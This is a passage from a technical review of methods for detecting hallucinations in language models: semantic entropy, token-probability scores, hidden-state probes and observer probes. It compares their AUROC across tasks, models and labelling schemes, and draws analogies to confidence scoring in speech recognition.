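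In that study, a sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best. The answers hardly varied at low temperatures and became less accurate at high ones. Someone has to choose the temperature, just as someone has to choose the acoustic scale in a lattice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wordings. They also describe a discrete version that ignores token probabilities and counts how many samples fall into each group. If nine of ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The discrete version performed about as well as the full version and needs only the text of the answers.

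Longer texts need extra steps, because two samples of a biography may cover different events without contradicting each other. The researchers had GPT-4 write about 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Ranking the claims by average semantic entropy over their questions worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

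### Different tasks favour different scores

Semantic entropy is not always the best choice. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared about 30 scores on question answering, translation and summarisation. The table shows prediction rejection ratios for two open models, grouped by output length in characters. A ratio of 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

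| Score | 1–2 | 25–85 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Strength of entailment among samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability performed best on the shortest outputs, which leave little room for rewording, but much worse than other scores on long ones. The score in the last row, which uses graded entailment instead of strict groups, held up best. But the columns differ in task as well as length. The shortest outputs include letters chosen in multiple-choice exams, and the longest include worked solutions to maths problems. For summaries, most scores based on token probabilities were no better than random.

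The ranking of the scores also changes between sets of short questions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested two commercial models on six benchmarks. The lowest token probability was among the best scores on questions people had typed into Google, but among the worst on school maths problems. A good score was still useful. On the Google questions, keeping only answers that scored above 0.6 raised accuracy from 28% to 63%.

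Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, reached the same conclusion with newer models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o, on nine datasets that included code and long answers. They warn that a threshold chosen without data from the task is brittle. Posterior-based scores have no training set for new material to differ from, but someone still has to choose the score and the threshold, and both choices depend on the material.

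### One token instead of ten answers

Sampling ten extra answers is expensive, so a cheap score that did equally well would be valuable. In 2026, Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, looked only at the first token that carries content, skipping openings such as "Answer:". They took the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescaled them to sum to 1, and computed

confidence = 1 − H / log 100

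where H is the entropy. A value of 1 means that a single token has all the probability.

The experiments used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of two factual question sets. Semantic agreement here is the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the model's main answer.

| Score | AUROC, PopQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
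| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence needs only one answer, compared with eleven for semantic agreement. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is fairer to call it as good as semantic agreement than better. Combining the two in a logistic regression raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that they mostly measure the same uncertainty.

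This makes sense for short answers, where the first token usually determines which name or number the model gives. It would work less well if the candidates were "John Keats" and "John Milton", because the model could give "John" a high probability without strongly favouring either surname. Gabriel and Wang don't claim that the result extends to long answers or larger models.

Both leading scores were also much worse at ranking answers on TriviaQA than on PopQA, although both sets contain factual questions in English and the models answered more of the TriviaQA questions correctly (59%, compared with 24% for PopQA).

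### Asking the model

The remaining approach is to have the model judge its own answer. This needs no labelled errors, but it fits the posterior-based family only loosely, because a stated confidence is itself generated text. In P(True), a version from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the user shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

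P(True) seems to need a large model. Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than random with models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.698, with better results for larger models, but their prompts included up to 20 labelled examples.

A model's stated percentage confidence requires only its text output, but how well it works depends heavily on the task. In the LM-Polygraph comparison, stated confidence was the best text-only score on multiple-choice exams but clearly worse than sampling on open questions. On the exams, samples can't differ much because the only possible outputs are four letters. Bouchard and Chauhan had models label answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain. On one set of maths problems, the best of these judges had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for semantic entropy. The judges were 2023 models, and the researchers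 expect newer ones to judge better.

### False answers that never vary

All these scores measure how strongly a model favours an answer, which can be false. If a model repeats a common misconception 99% of the time, ten sampled answers will all repeat it in about nine cases out of ten, and semantic entropy in those cases will be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the study that "this new method won't catch" consistent mistakes.

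Agreement between samples becomes a less reliable score as more of the model's errors are consistent. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and its samples agree completely on 500 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones. Those 600 answers all get the best possible score, but 17% of them are wrong. No threshold or recalibration can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, because they all have the same score. Drawing more samples doesn't help either if the model always gives the same reply.

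The speech equivalent of a consistently confident hallucination is a wrong word with no competitor in the lattice, which Mangu and colleagues found at fewer than one position in a hundred. These studies give no comparable figure for language models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a large share of errors, since semantic entropy predicts errors so well, but with an AUROC of 0.79, many errors could still be consistent ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* combines token scores with semantic ones because they fail in different cases, and still reports that consistently confident hallucinations are hard to identify.

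An ensemble might catch some of them, because disagreement between separately trained models revealed the copied French sentences that ordinary confidence scores missed. But models trained on the same text would probably learn the same misconceptions, and Kuhn and colleagues note that training several large models is often too expensive.

### A question does not contain its answer

A clear recording contains the evidence a speech recogniser needs to tell "ship" from "sheep". If the recording is poor, the recogniser's probabilities usually spread over more words. A language model asked "When was this chemist born?" has to rely on its training text, because the question doesn't contain the date. That text may have been wrong, or may have mentioned the chemist once or never.

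This weakens a safeguard that speech researchers could partly rely on. Noise, an unfamiliar accent or another language changes the input in ways that tend to make a recogniser less certain. But a question to a language model about an obscure chemist looks much like one about a famous chemist, apart from the name. The closest case in speech recognition is audio without speech, where confidence scores also missed most of the words the recogniser invented.

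Supplying a document makes a language model's task more like speech recognition, because the answer is then in the input. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Documents also help with checking answers. When Manakul and colleagues compared GPT-3's sentences with the opening paragraph of the real article instead of with samples, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding accurate sentences rose from 67.1% to 73.1%.

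### What later training does to the probabilities

Developers train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This rewards calibration directly, because the logarithmic penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. Later training instead rewards the model for following instructions and giving answers that people or automatic graders rate highly.

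Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and on questions like this one A is right 60% of the time. Sampling from those probabilities gives the right answer 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while always choosing A gives it 60% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1. If it reaches 1, the model is more accurate but far too confident, since A is still wrong 40% of the time. Semantic entropy falls from 0.67 to 0, so repeated sampling can no longer expose the error when A is wrong. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model, so the effect is partial in practice.

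Early evidence fits this account. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A version trained on human preferences was poorly calibrated, though setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the expected calibration error on a set of exam questions as 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after further training.

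Both results concern the letters of multiple-choice answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran et al., 2025) sampled free answers and grouped them by meaning. Base models were well calibrated over meanings too, but instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning before answering. Most people now use models that are tuned this way and reason before answering.

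Stated confidence may be less affected. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the percentages such models stated were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities. In Gabriel and Wang's tests, however, stated confidence was the worst method for ranking answers.

A poorly calibrated score can still rank answers well, and in that case recalibration is enough. Semantic entropy still had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size that Farquhar and colleagues tested, though all the models had been instruction-tuned. Vashurin and colleagues recalibrate with a rising piecewise-linear curve, much like the one that Evermann and Woodland fitted to lattice posteriors.

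Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration doesn't prevent false answers. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In such cases, a calibrated model would spread its probability over many dates, and sampling can detect that kind of uncertainty.

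"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucinations partly to benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower a model's score. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the threshold, which gives developers a reason to keep their models' confidence accurate.

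### When the provider hides the probabilities

Which of these scores a customer can use depends on what the provider returns.

| Available to the customer | Scores that can be computed |
|---|---|
| Text only | Agreement among samples, discrete semantic entropy, stated confidence |
| Text and token probabilities | Also sequence probability, perplexity, token entropy, first-token confidence, P(True), full semantic entropy |
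| The model itself | Also measures that read its internal activations |

Partial access to token probabilities causes smaller problems. GPT-3's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so Manakul and colleagues had to compute entropy from those five. This entropy did worse than the probability of the chosen tokens.

Detecting hallucinations without token probabilities seems to require more computation but lose little accuracy. Chauhan and colleagues trained small classifiers to combine the various scores, so the result is a learned measure built from posterior-based inputs. Combinations of text-only scores were nearly as good as combinations of all the scores, but required ten additional samples per answer. Combining token probabilities from a single answer offered little benefit. This is in some tension with the success of first-token confidence, but that result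 came from small open models giving short factual answers, whereas the commercial models here also had to solve maths problems and write code.

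## Detectors trained on a language model's internal states

Anyone who can run a language model on their own hardware can read its internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from those numbers whether an answer is wrong. If the speech results carry over, a probe, as a learned measure, should beat posterior-based measures on material similar to its training data and may lose to them on other material. It might also detect false answers that the model repeats in every sample, which measures of agreement between samples can't.

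### How to build a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its hidden state, with 4,096 entries in many models of around 7 billion parameters. The simplest probe takes one such vector, h, and applies logistic regression:

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The term w · h is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and training sets the weights and the constant b. Developers usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) fitted 5,120 weights to 15,090 labelled responses and got an AUROC of 0.9995 on those responses but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing each vector to 512 numbers first raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on the weights worked about as well.

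The developer must also choose which token's vector to read. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared several token positions on trivia questions. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, which they located with the help of another language model prompt. The AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A probe at that point can only estimate whether the model tends to get such questions right.

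The best layer for a detector to read is usually between the middle and the end of the model. The first layers are still processing the input, and the last ones mainly predict the next token. Developers generally try several layers and keep the one that works best on held-out labelled answers.

For short factual questions, researchers label the model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer, either by matching strings or by asking another language model. For answers based on a document, people may mark the unsupported passages. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) uses a typical method. It joins the vectors from the last token of the question and the second-to-last token of the response, rescales every entry to the same average and spread, and fits a logistic regression to answers labelled correct or hallucinated.

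### Errors that never vary

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe adds anything to repeated sampling. They drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one most likely to be right. For some questions, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once. A majority vote usually fails on these questions, but choosing with the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases.

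So the hidden states contained information about correctness that the frequency of the answers did not reveal. This is encouraging for detecting consistent errors, but the researchers trained the probe on the same kind of question they tested it on. The probe also had a correct answer to choose from, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on questions the model never answers correctly.

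### One direction in the hidden states

Many researchers have built more elaborate probes, but logistic regression seems to be enough on familiar data. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read ready-made factual and hallucinated responses. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

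δ = average hallucinated vector − average factual vector

Removing this one direction from the vectors lowered AUROC to 0.499, no better than guessing. Scoring each response by its position along δ alone gave 0.834. Logistic regression on the whole vector, with a strong penalty on large weights, gave 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated designs did better. On the same responses, perplexity scored 0.533 and P(True) 0.660.

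This comparison favours the probe because the models had not written the responses. Manakul and colleagues found that one model's token probabilities are poor at detecting false sentences written by another.

The result also depends on these paired examples, in which the researchers control what is true and what is false. Lee and colleagues took δ from paired examples in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and applied it to 817 examples with model-generated answers. The AUROC was 0.477, whereas δ alone had scored 0.815 on the paired examples in a closely related model. High scores on prepared text are therefore a poor guide to how well a probe will detect a model's own mistakes, even on the same benchmark.

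### New subjects

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) tested detectors on topics left out of their training. They composed about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They drew most of the sentences from tables and made false versions by swapping in a value from another row. For each topic, they trained a small neural network on the language model's hidden states for sentences from the other five.

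The network labelled 71% of sentences correctly on average with one model of 6.7 billion parameters, and 83% with another of 7 billion. With the first model, a posterior-based method was right 56% of the time. This method compared the sentence's probability after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". The network did better on all six topics, though its lead was smallest on chemical elements, at 62% against 57%.

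The first model then wrote 245 sentences of its own, and people judged 48.6% of them to be true. On these sentences, the probe's accuracy fell to 64% at the best layer because it labelled too many of them true. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.88, a value set using 30% of the sentences, raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Some of the loss therefore came from the threshold rather than the ranking, as with speech confidence scores on unfamiliar material.

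Lee and colleagues' directions help explain why a new subject reduces a detector's performance only to a limited extent. They split TruthfulQA into two halves with different categories of question and computed the direction δ separately for each. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) averaged 0.85. Between different datasets it averaged only 0.12. The direction was therefore largely the same for different subjects within one dataset, but almost unrelated across datasets that differed in format and in the kind of hallucination.

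### Probes trained on uncertainty

A probe can predict the model's uncertainty instead of whether its answer is correct. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy, and split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state of a single answer. The probe therefore learns to approximate a posterior-based measure, and training it requires no answers labelled right or wrong. Once trained, it needs only one answer per question, without the ten extra ones required to compute semantic entropy.

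As a check, the researchers gave a model passages that contained the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted uncertainty also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

On questions like those in their training data, these probes detected wrong answers about as well as ordinary probes trained on correctness. On question sets left out of training, their AUROC was 2.2 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that an ordinary probe may learn which subjects the model gets wrong in the training data, which doesn't help with other subjects. Uncertainty probes can also take shortcuts. One of the four question sets contained many yes-no questions, whose answers can't vary much in meaning, so a probe could have predicted low entropy fairly well just by recognising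 those questions.

On the new question sets, however, the probes ranked answers less well than the sampling-based scores they were meant to replace: semantic entropy, ordinary entropy over the samples, and P(True) with examples in the prompt. Every set consisted of factual questions, so a fairly mild shift was enough to make the probes perform worse than these scores.

*SeSE* (2025) found the same ranking with a different sampling-based score. A logistic regression trained to predict correctness performed much worse on unfamiliar data, and the sampling-based score beat it on both familiar and unfamiliar data. P(True) with worked examples in the prompt also did worse on unfamiliar data, whereas Kossen and colleagues found that the source of the examples usually made little difference.

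A developer who can generate only one answer per question needs to compare the detector instead with the probability the model assigned to the tokens in that answer.

### New tasks

Orgad and colleagues made that comparison for ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense puzzles, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the other nine. Most scored above 0.5, and earlier researchers had taken such scores as evidence of a general signal for truth.

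They then subtracted the AUROC of a simple posterior-based score on the same target dataset. This score was the lowest logit (a token's raw score before the softmax) among the tokens of the exact answer. Most of the apparent transfer disappeared, and the probes rarely beat the logit score by a meaningful amount.

The test favoured the probes in two ways. The researchers chose the layer and token using the target dataset, and they counted a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUROC of 0.35 became 0.65. A developer without labelled answers from the new task wouldn't know to reverse the ranking.

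The main exceptions were tasks that require similar skills. Probes trained on one set of factual questions worked on others, and probes also transferred between common-sense reasoning tasks. This fits the evidence on new subjects and suggests that different kinds of task produce different patterns in the hidden states.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that change less between datasets. At each layer, attention updates the hidden state with information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's weights. The paper's score measures how closely the update follows the attention pattern. It is low when attention dominates the update and high when the feed-forward network does. Averaging over the tokens leaves one number per layer, about 30 to 40 in all, which a small neural network turns into a confidence score.

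The AUROC of this probe dropped by an average of 8.6% on datasets it was not trained on, compared with 10.2% for Azaria and Mitchell's design and 11.7% for a semantic entropy probe. Zhang and colleagues also tested length-normalised entropy, which requires no training, on the same four datasets. The table averages the results over three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its figures for new datasets assume the same drop for every model, and they are given as ranges because the percentages could mean either points of AUROC or a share of the original score.

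| Detector | AUROC, own dataset | AUROC, another dataset (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.79 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's design | 0.76 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.68 | 0.68 |

All three probes got worse. The ICR Probe probably still did slightly better than entropy, Azaria and Mitchell's design did about as well, and the semantic entropy probe did clearly worse. How well each probe performed initially matters more here than how much its performance dropped.

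Lee and colleagues also compare probes with perplexity and P(True), although their probes had the advantage of 500 labelled examples from the target dataset. HaluEval and FaithDial both consist of dialogues. The probe results are for one model, while the perplexity and P(True) results are averages over three models.

| Target dataset | Probe trained there | Probe moved there | Perplexity | P(True) |
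|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.926 | 0.694–0.716 | 0.594 | 0.621 |
| HaluEval dialogues | 0.936 | 0.742–0.746 | 0.445 | 0.812 |
| FaithDial | 0.931 | 0.641–0.679 | 0.560 | 0.548 |

When transferred to a new dataset, the probes lost at least 0.19 AUROC in all three cases, but they still beat both perplexity and asking the model directly on two of the three datasets. On the HaluEval dialogues, asking the model directly worked better than using a transferred probe. These are again paired examples, so perplexity had the same disadvantage as before.

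A larger change of task can reduce a probe's performance almost to chance. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trained vectors into the model's input, which act like an instruction but don't correspond to words. The model's weights stay fixed, and a linear probe takes the resulting hidden state as input. Mrykhin and Malykh tested the method on trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions. In the table, the results on familiar questions come from a model with 8 billion parameters. For the held-out results, they trained on two of the question sets and tested on the third, using a different model with 12 billion parameters.

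| Questions | Familiar: linear probe | Familiar: with trained vectors | Held out: linear probe | Held out: with trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.549 | 0.625 |
| Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.839 | 0.568 | 0.516 |
| Medicine | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.512 | 0.527 |

The trained vectors clearly helped on familiar questions, but gave a reliable benefit on only one held-out set. The held-out test did not include a posterior-based score. For trivia, Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence reached 0.764 with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, well above 0.625. Because the models and prompts differ, this only weakly suggests that the simpler score would have done better.

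### A new generating model

A probe that reads the generating model's hidden states can't simply be moved to another model. The other model's vectors may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, an entry may not mean the same thing. Updating the same model raises a similar problem, because retraining changes a model far more than a change in numerical precision does, and even that can make a probe less accurate. Rathmayr and colleagues found this by accident when they ran the same model at a different precision from the one used in training, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

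One detector avoids depending on the model that wrote the response by using an observer, a separate model that reads the source passages, the question and the finished response without generating any text. A probe averages the observer's hidden states over the response's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the average to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression to detect hallucinations, defined as statements that the passages don't support. Because the observer needs only text, the method also works on responses from closed models.

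The training and test data came from RAGTruth, a benchmark with labelled responses from six generating models. The probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894 with observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers also asked each observer whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. The AUROC of this score was between 0.418 and 0.728, at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same observer. They used one prompt without tuning it, so a better prompt might close some of the gap.

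To simulate a new generator, they removed one of the six generators from training, along with every passage and question used in the test. The average AUROC changed by only 0.003, and they estimated that the loss could be about 0.02. Even with that loss, the probe would still rank responses much better than the direct question. But all six generators date from 2023, and a recent model may make mistakes that are harder to see.

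Two other studies found that detectors work across generators. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's output typically stayed within 0.02 to 0.04 of their usual performance when tested on text from four other models. Mrykhin and Malykh found that detectors generally worked best on their own model's answers. However, the best detector for a given generator was typically the one built on the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, so using a stronger model to read the answer helped more than having access to the hidden states that produced it.

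Thresholds were less stable across generators than rankings. GPT-4 hallucinated in 9.3% of its RAGTruth responses and a smaller model in 55.8%. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the observer probe's F1 was 0.763 over all responses but about 0.40 for the two generators with hallucination rates near 10%. Much of that drop is due to the lower base rate.

Changing the task lowered the observer probes' scores more than changing the generator did. On HaluEval, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, but 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. Lee and colleagues report a P(True) score of 0.812 for HaluEval dialogues, slightly above the probes' best dialogue score, though it comes from different models.

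*PARALLAX* (2026) reports far worse results for probes on RAGTruth. None of the 22 methods it tested did significantly better than chance on that benchmark, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, although supervised probes reached 0.91 on another. The choice of activations may explain part of the conflict. In a preliminary test by Rathmayr and colleagues, averaging activations over the whole response gave 0.733 to 0.803, while using only the second-to-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703. Even the lower range is well above the *PARALLAX* results.

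*PARALLAX* also warns that a detector may detect wording rather than hallucination, and uses a text-only classifier as a control. Rathmayr and colleagues checked one such shortcut, response length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the probe's score just slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

### What counts as a new speaker

A new speaker changes the input to a speech recogniser but not the recogniser itself. The closest counterpart for a language model is a new user whose writing differs, such as someone who writes in a dialect, in a second language or with many spelling mistakes. Changing the language model is more like replacing the recogniser, which speech researchers treat as a separate problem because it changes the scores themselves.

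With observer probes, the generator's text is the observer's input, so a new generator does resemble a new speaker. RAGTruth suits this comparison well because all six generators responded to the same passages and questions. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of changing the writer from that of changing the subject, which the test of speech confidence measures on TED speakers could not do. The small loss suggests that observer probes work well on a new generator's text. The analogy is loose, though, because accents and children's voices can make words hard to recognise, while all six generators write fluent English.

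The studies here provide much less evidence about users, though Azaria and Mitchell give one suggestive example. Their probe gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a score of 0.99 for truth, and 0.71 when they misspelt the surname. The misspelling made the sentence about 190 billion times less probable, so the probe's score changed far less than the raw probability. But when they replaced "basketball player" with the rare word "basketeer", the probe's score fell to 0.05. Wording can evidently mislead a probe too, but three sentences are too few to estimate how often.

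### What might improve transfer

Using fewer features seems to help a little. The ICR Probe, with a few dozen inputs, lost 1.6 percentage points less between datasets than Azaria and Mitchell's design, which reads thousands. Its features also measure something different, so the benefit may not come from their number. In their speech work, Waldendorf and colleagues improved one detector's results on telephone calls by cutting it to 99 features. But compression can discard useful information. When Lee and colleagues reduced each vector to two numbers, AUROC on familiar data fell from 0.952 to 0.910.

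More varied training data helps when it covers the kind of change the detector will face. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on several generators, which may be why leaving one out lowered performance so little. In Mrykhin and Malykh's work, training a probe on two tasks did not prepare it for the third. More data does not easily make up for a poor match. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on up to 428,619 answers to questions without source passages, labelled by overlap with a reference answer. On RAGTruth these probes scored 0.642 to 0.723, far below the probes trained on 15,090 better-matched responses. Differences in how they built the two sets of probes explain some of the gap, but it was still at least 0.080 after they removed the largest difference.

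*Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detectors, states that more supervision often raises a detector's accuracy on data similar to its training set but makes it transfer less well to other models, subjects and definitions of a hallucination. A probe trained on labelled data learns the details of its training set along with the signal of hallucination, so more data of the same kind may strengthen both.

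Adding a posterior-based score to the probe's inputs is the most obvious remedy but has the least direct evidence. Speech researchers did this from the start, and the posterior was often their most useful input. Azaria and Mitchell proposed adding token probabilities but suspected that they might be redundant. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call combining trained detectors with uncertainty scores promising. Kossen and colleagues found that training on uncertainty improved transfer, which gives some indirect support, although they used uncertainty as the training target rather than as an input.

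Averaging different kinds of evidence can help on familiar data. Rathmayr and colleagues combined their best observer probe, which scored 0.894, with a text-based detector of unsupported passages, which scored 0.864, and the combination reached 0.924. Testing probes on new tasks, with and without token probabilities as inputs, would show whether uncertainty helps similarly there.

### Larger models

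Most of these transfer tests used models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Kossen and colleagues used the largest, at 70 billion parameters, and found that uncertainty probes beat ordinary ones on new question sets by 2.2 to 7.9 points.

Lee and colleagues tested 25 models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on familiar paired examples and found that AUROC generally rose with size. On TruthfulQA, it ranged from about 0.87 for the smallest models to 0.98 for the best. Mrykhin and Malykh tested linear probes on answers that the models wrote themselves and found no such trend. Between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, AUROC fell from 0.766 to 0.755 on trivia and from 0.821 to 0.704 on mathematics, and rose only on the medical questions, from 0.514 to 0.737. Prepared examples contain the same errors for every model, whereas a larger model gets more of the easier questions right, so the errors it still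 makes may be harder to detect. Lee and colleagues caution that nobody has verified their simple signal in models with more than 400 billion parameters.

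## Labelled answers for testing and refitting detectors

Speech researchers can label recognition errors automatically by aligning the output with a reference transcript, because a recording usually has one correct wording. Language model answers are harder to label this way because a question can have many correct answers, and an answer can be partly right, rest on a disputed fact, or leave out something important. Long answers also need to be split into separate claims before anyone can check them.

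*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two criteria for labelling answers. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. Suppose the question is "Who was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes?" and the reference answer is "Marie Curie". "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris" and "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw" both fail reference faithfulness, because the reference doesn't mention a birthplace. Only the Paris answer fails factual correctness, because Curie was born in Warsaw. Neither criterion penalises omissions, much as word-level confidence scores ignore skipped words.

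The labelling scheme also needs a rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026) groups it with correct answers. If a model refuses 100 of 1,000 questions, the choice between these rules changes the hallucination base rate by 10 percentage points.

### What people can label reliably

Checking an answer against long documents is difficult even for trained people. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two agreed. The researchers therefore collected up to six labels per sample.

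They then gave each answer the label of its worst sentence. This common rule makes long answers more likely to count as hallucinations. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a twenty-sentence answer has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence.

Some benchmarks avoid this work by asking a model to write false answers, but those answers are too easy to detect. A fine-tuned detector in the same study had an F1 of 0.996 on such a benchmark, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two benchmarks of naturally occurring hallucinations.

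### Labels from word overlap

Many detector studies have labelled short answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual version is

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

An answer counts as correct if its F1 exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Jane Austen". The reply "The novel Pride and Prejudice was written by the author Jane Austen" has 12 words, so its F1 is 4/14, or 0.29, and it is labelled a hallucination at a threshold of 0.3. The wrong answer "Jane Smith" has an F1 of 0.5 and is labelled correct at the same threshold.

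Janiak and colleagues tested how much such labels affect how good detectors appear. They had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer about 11,600 questions from three datasets. They labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge, then calculated each detector's AUROC with each set of labels. Eigenscore, one of the detectors, measures how much the model's internal vectors vary between sampled answers. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

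| Detector | Mistral: overlap labels | Mistral: judge labels | Llama: overlap labels | Llama: judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |

Eigenscore looks best for both models with overlap labels, but semantic entropy looks best with judge labels. The largest single drop was in perplexity's score with Mistral on one dataset, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% fall, but it divides the difference by the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score.

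People who checked 200 of the answers agreed with the judge much more often than with ROUGE-L. They found 74% of the answers that the judge marked as wrong to be wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE-L marked as wrong. The sample was chosen to represent conflicts between the two methods, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

### How a detector profits from the labeller's mistakes

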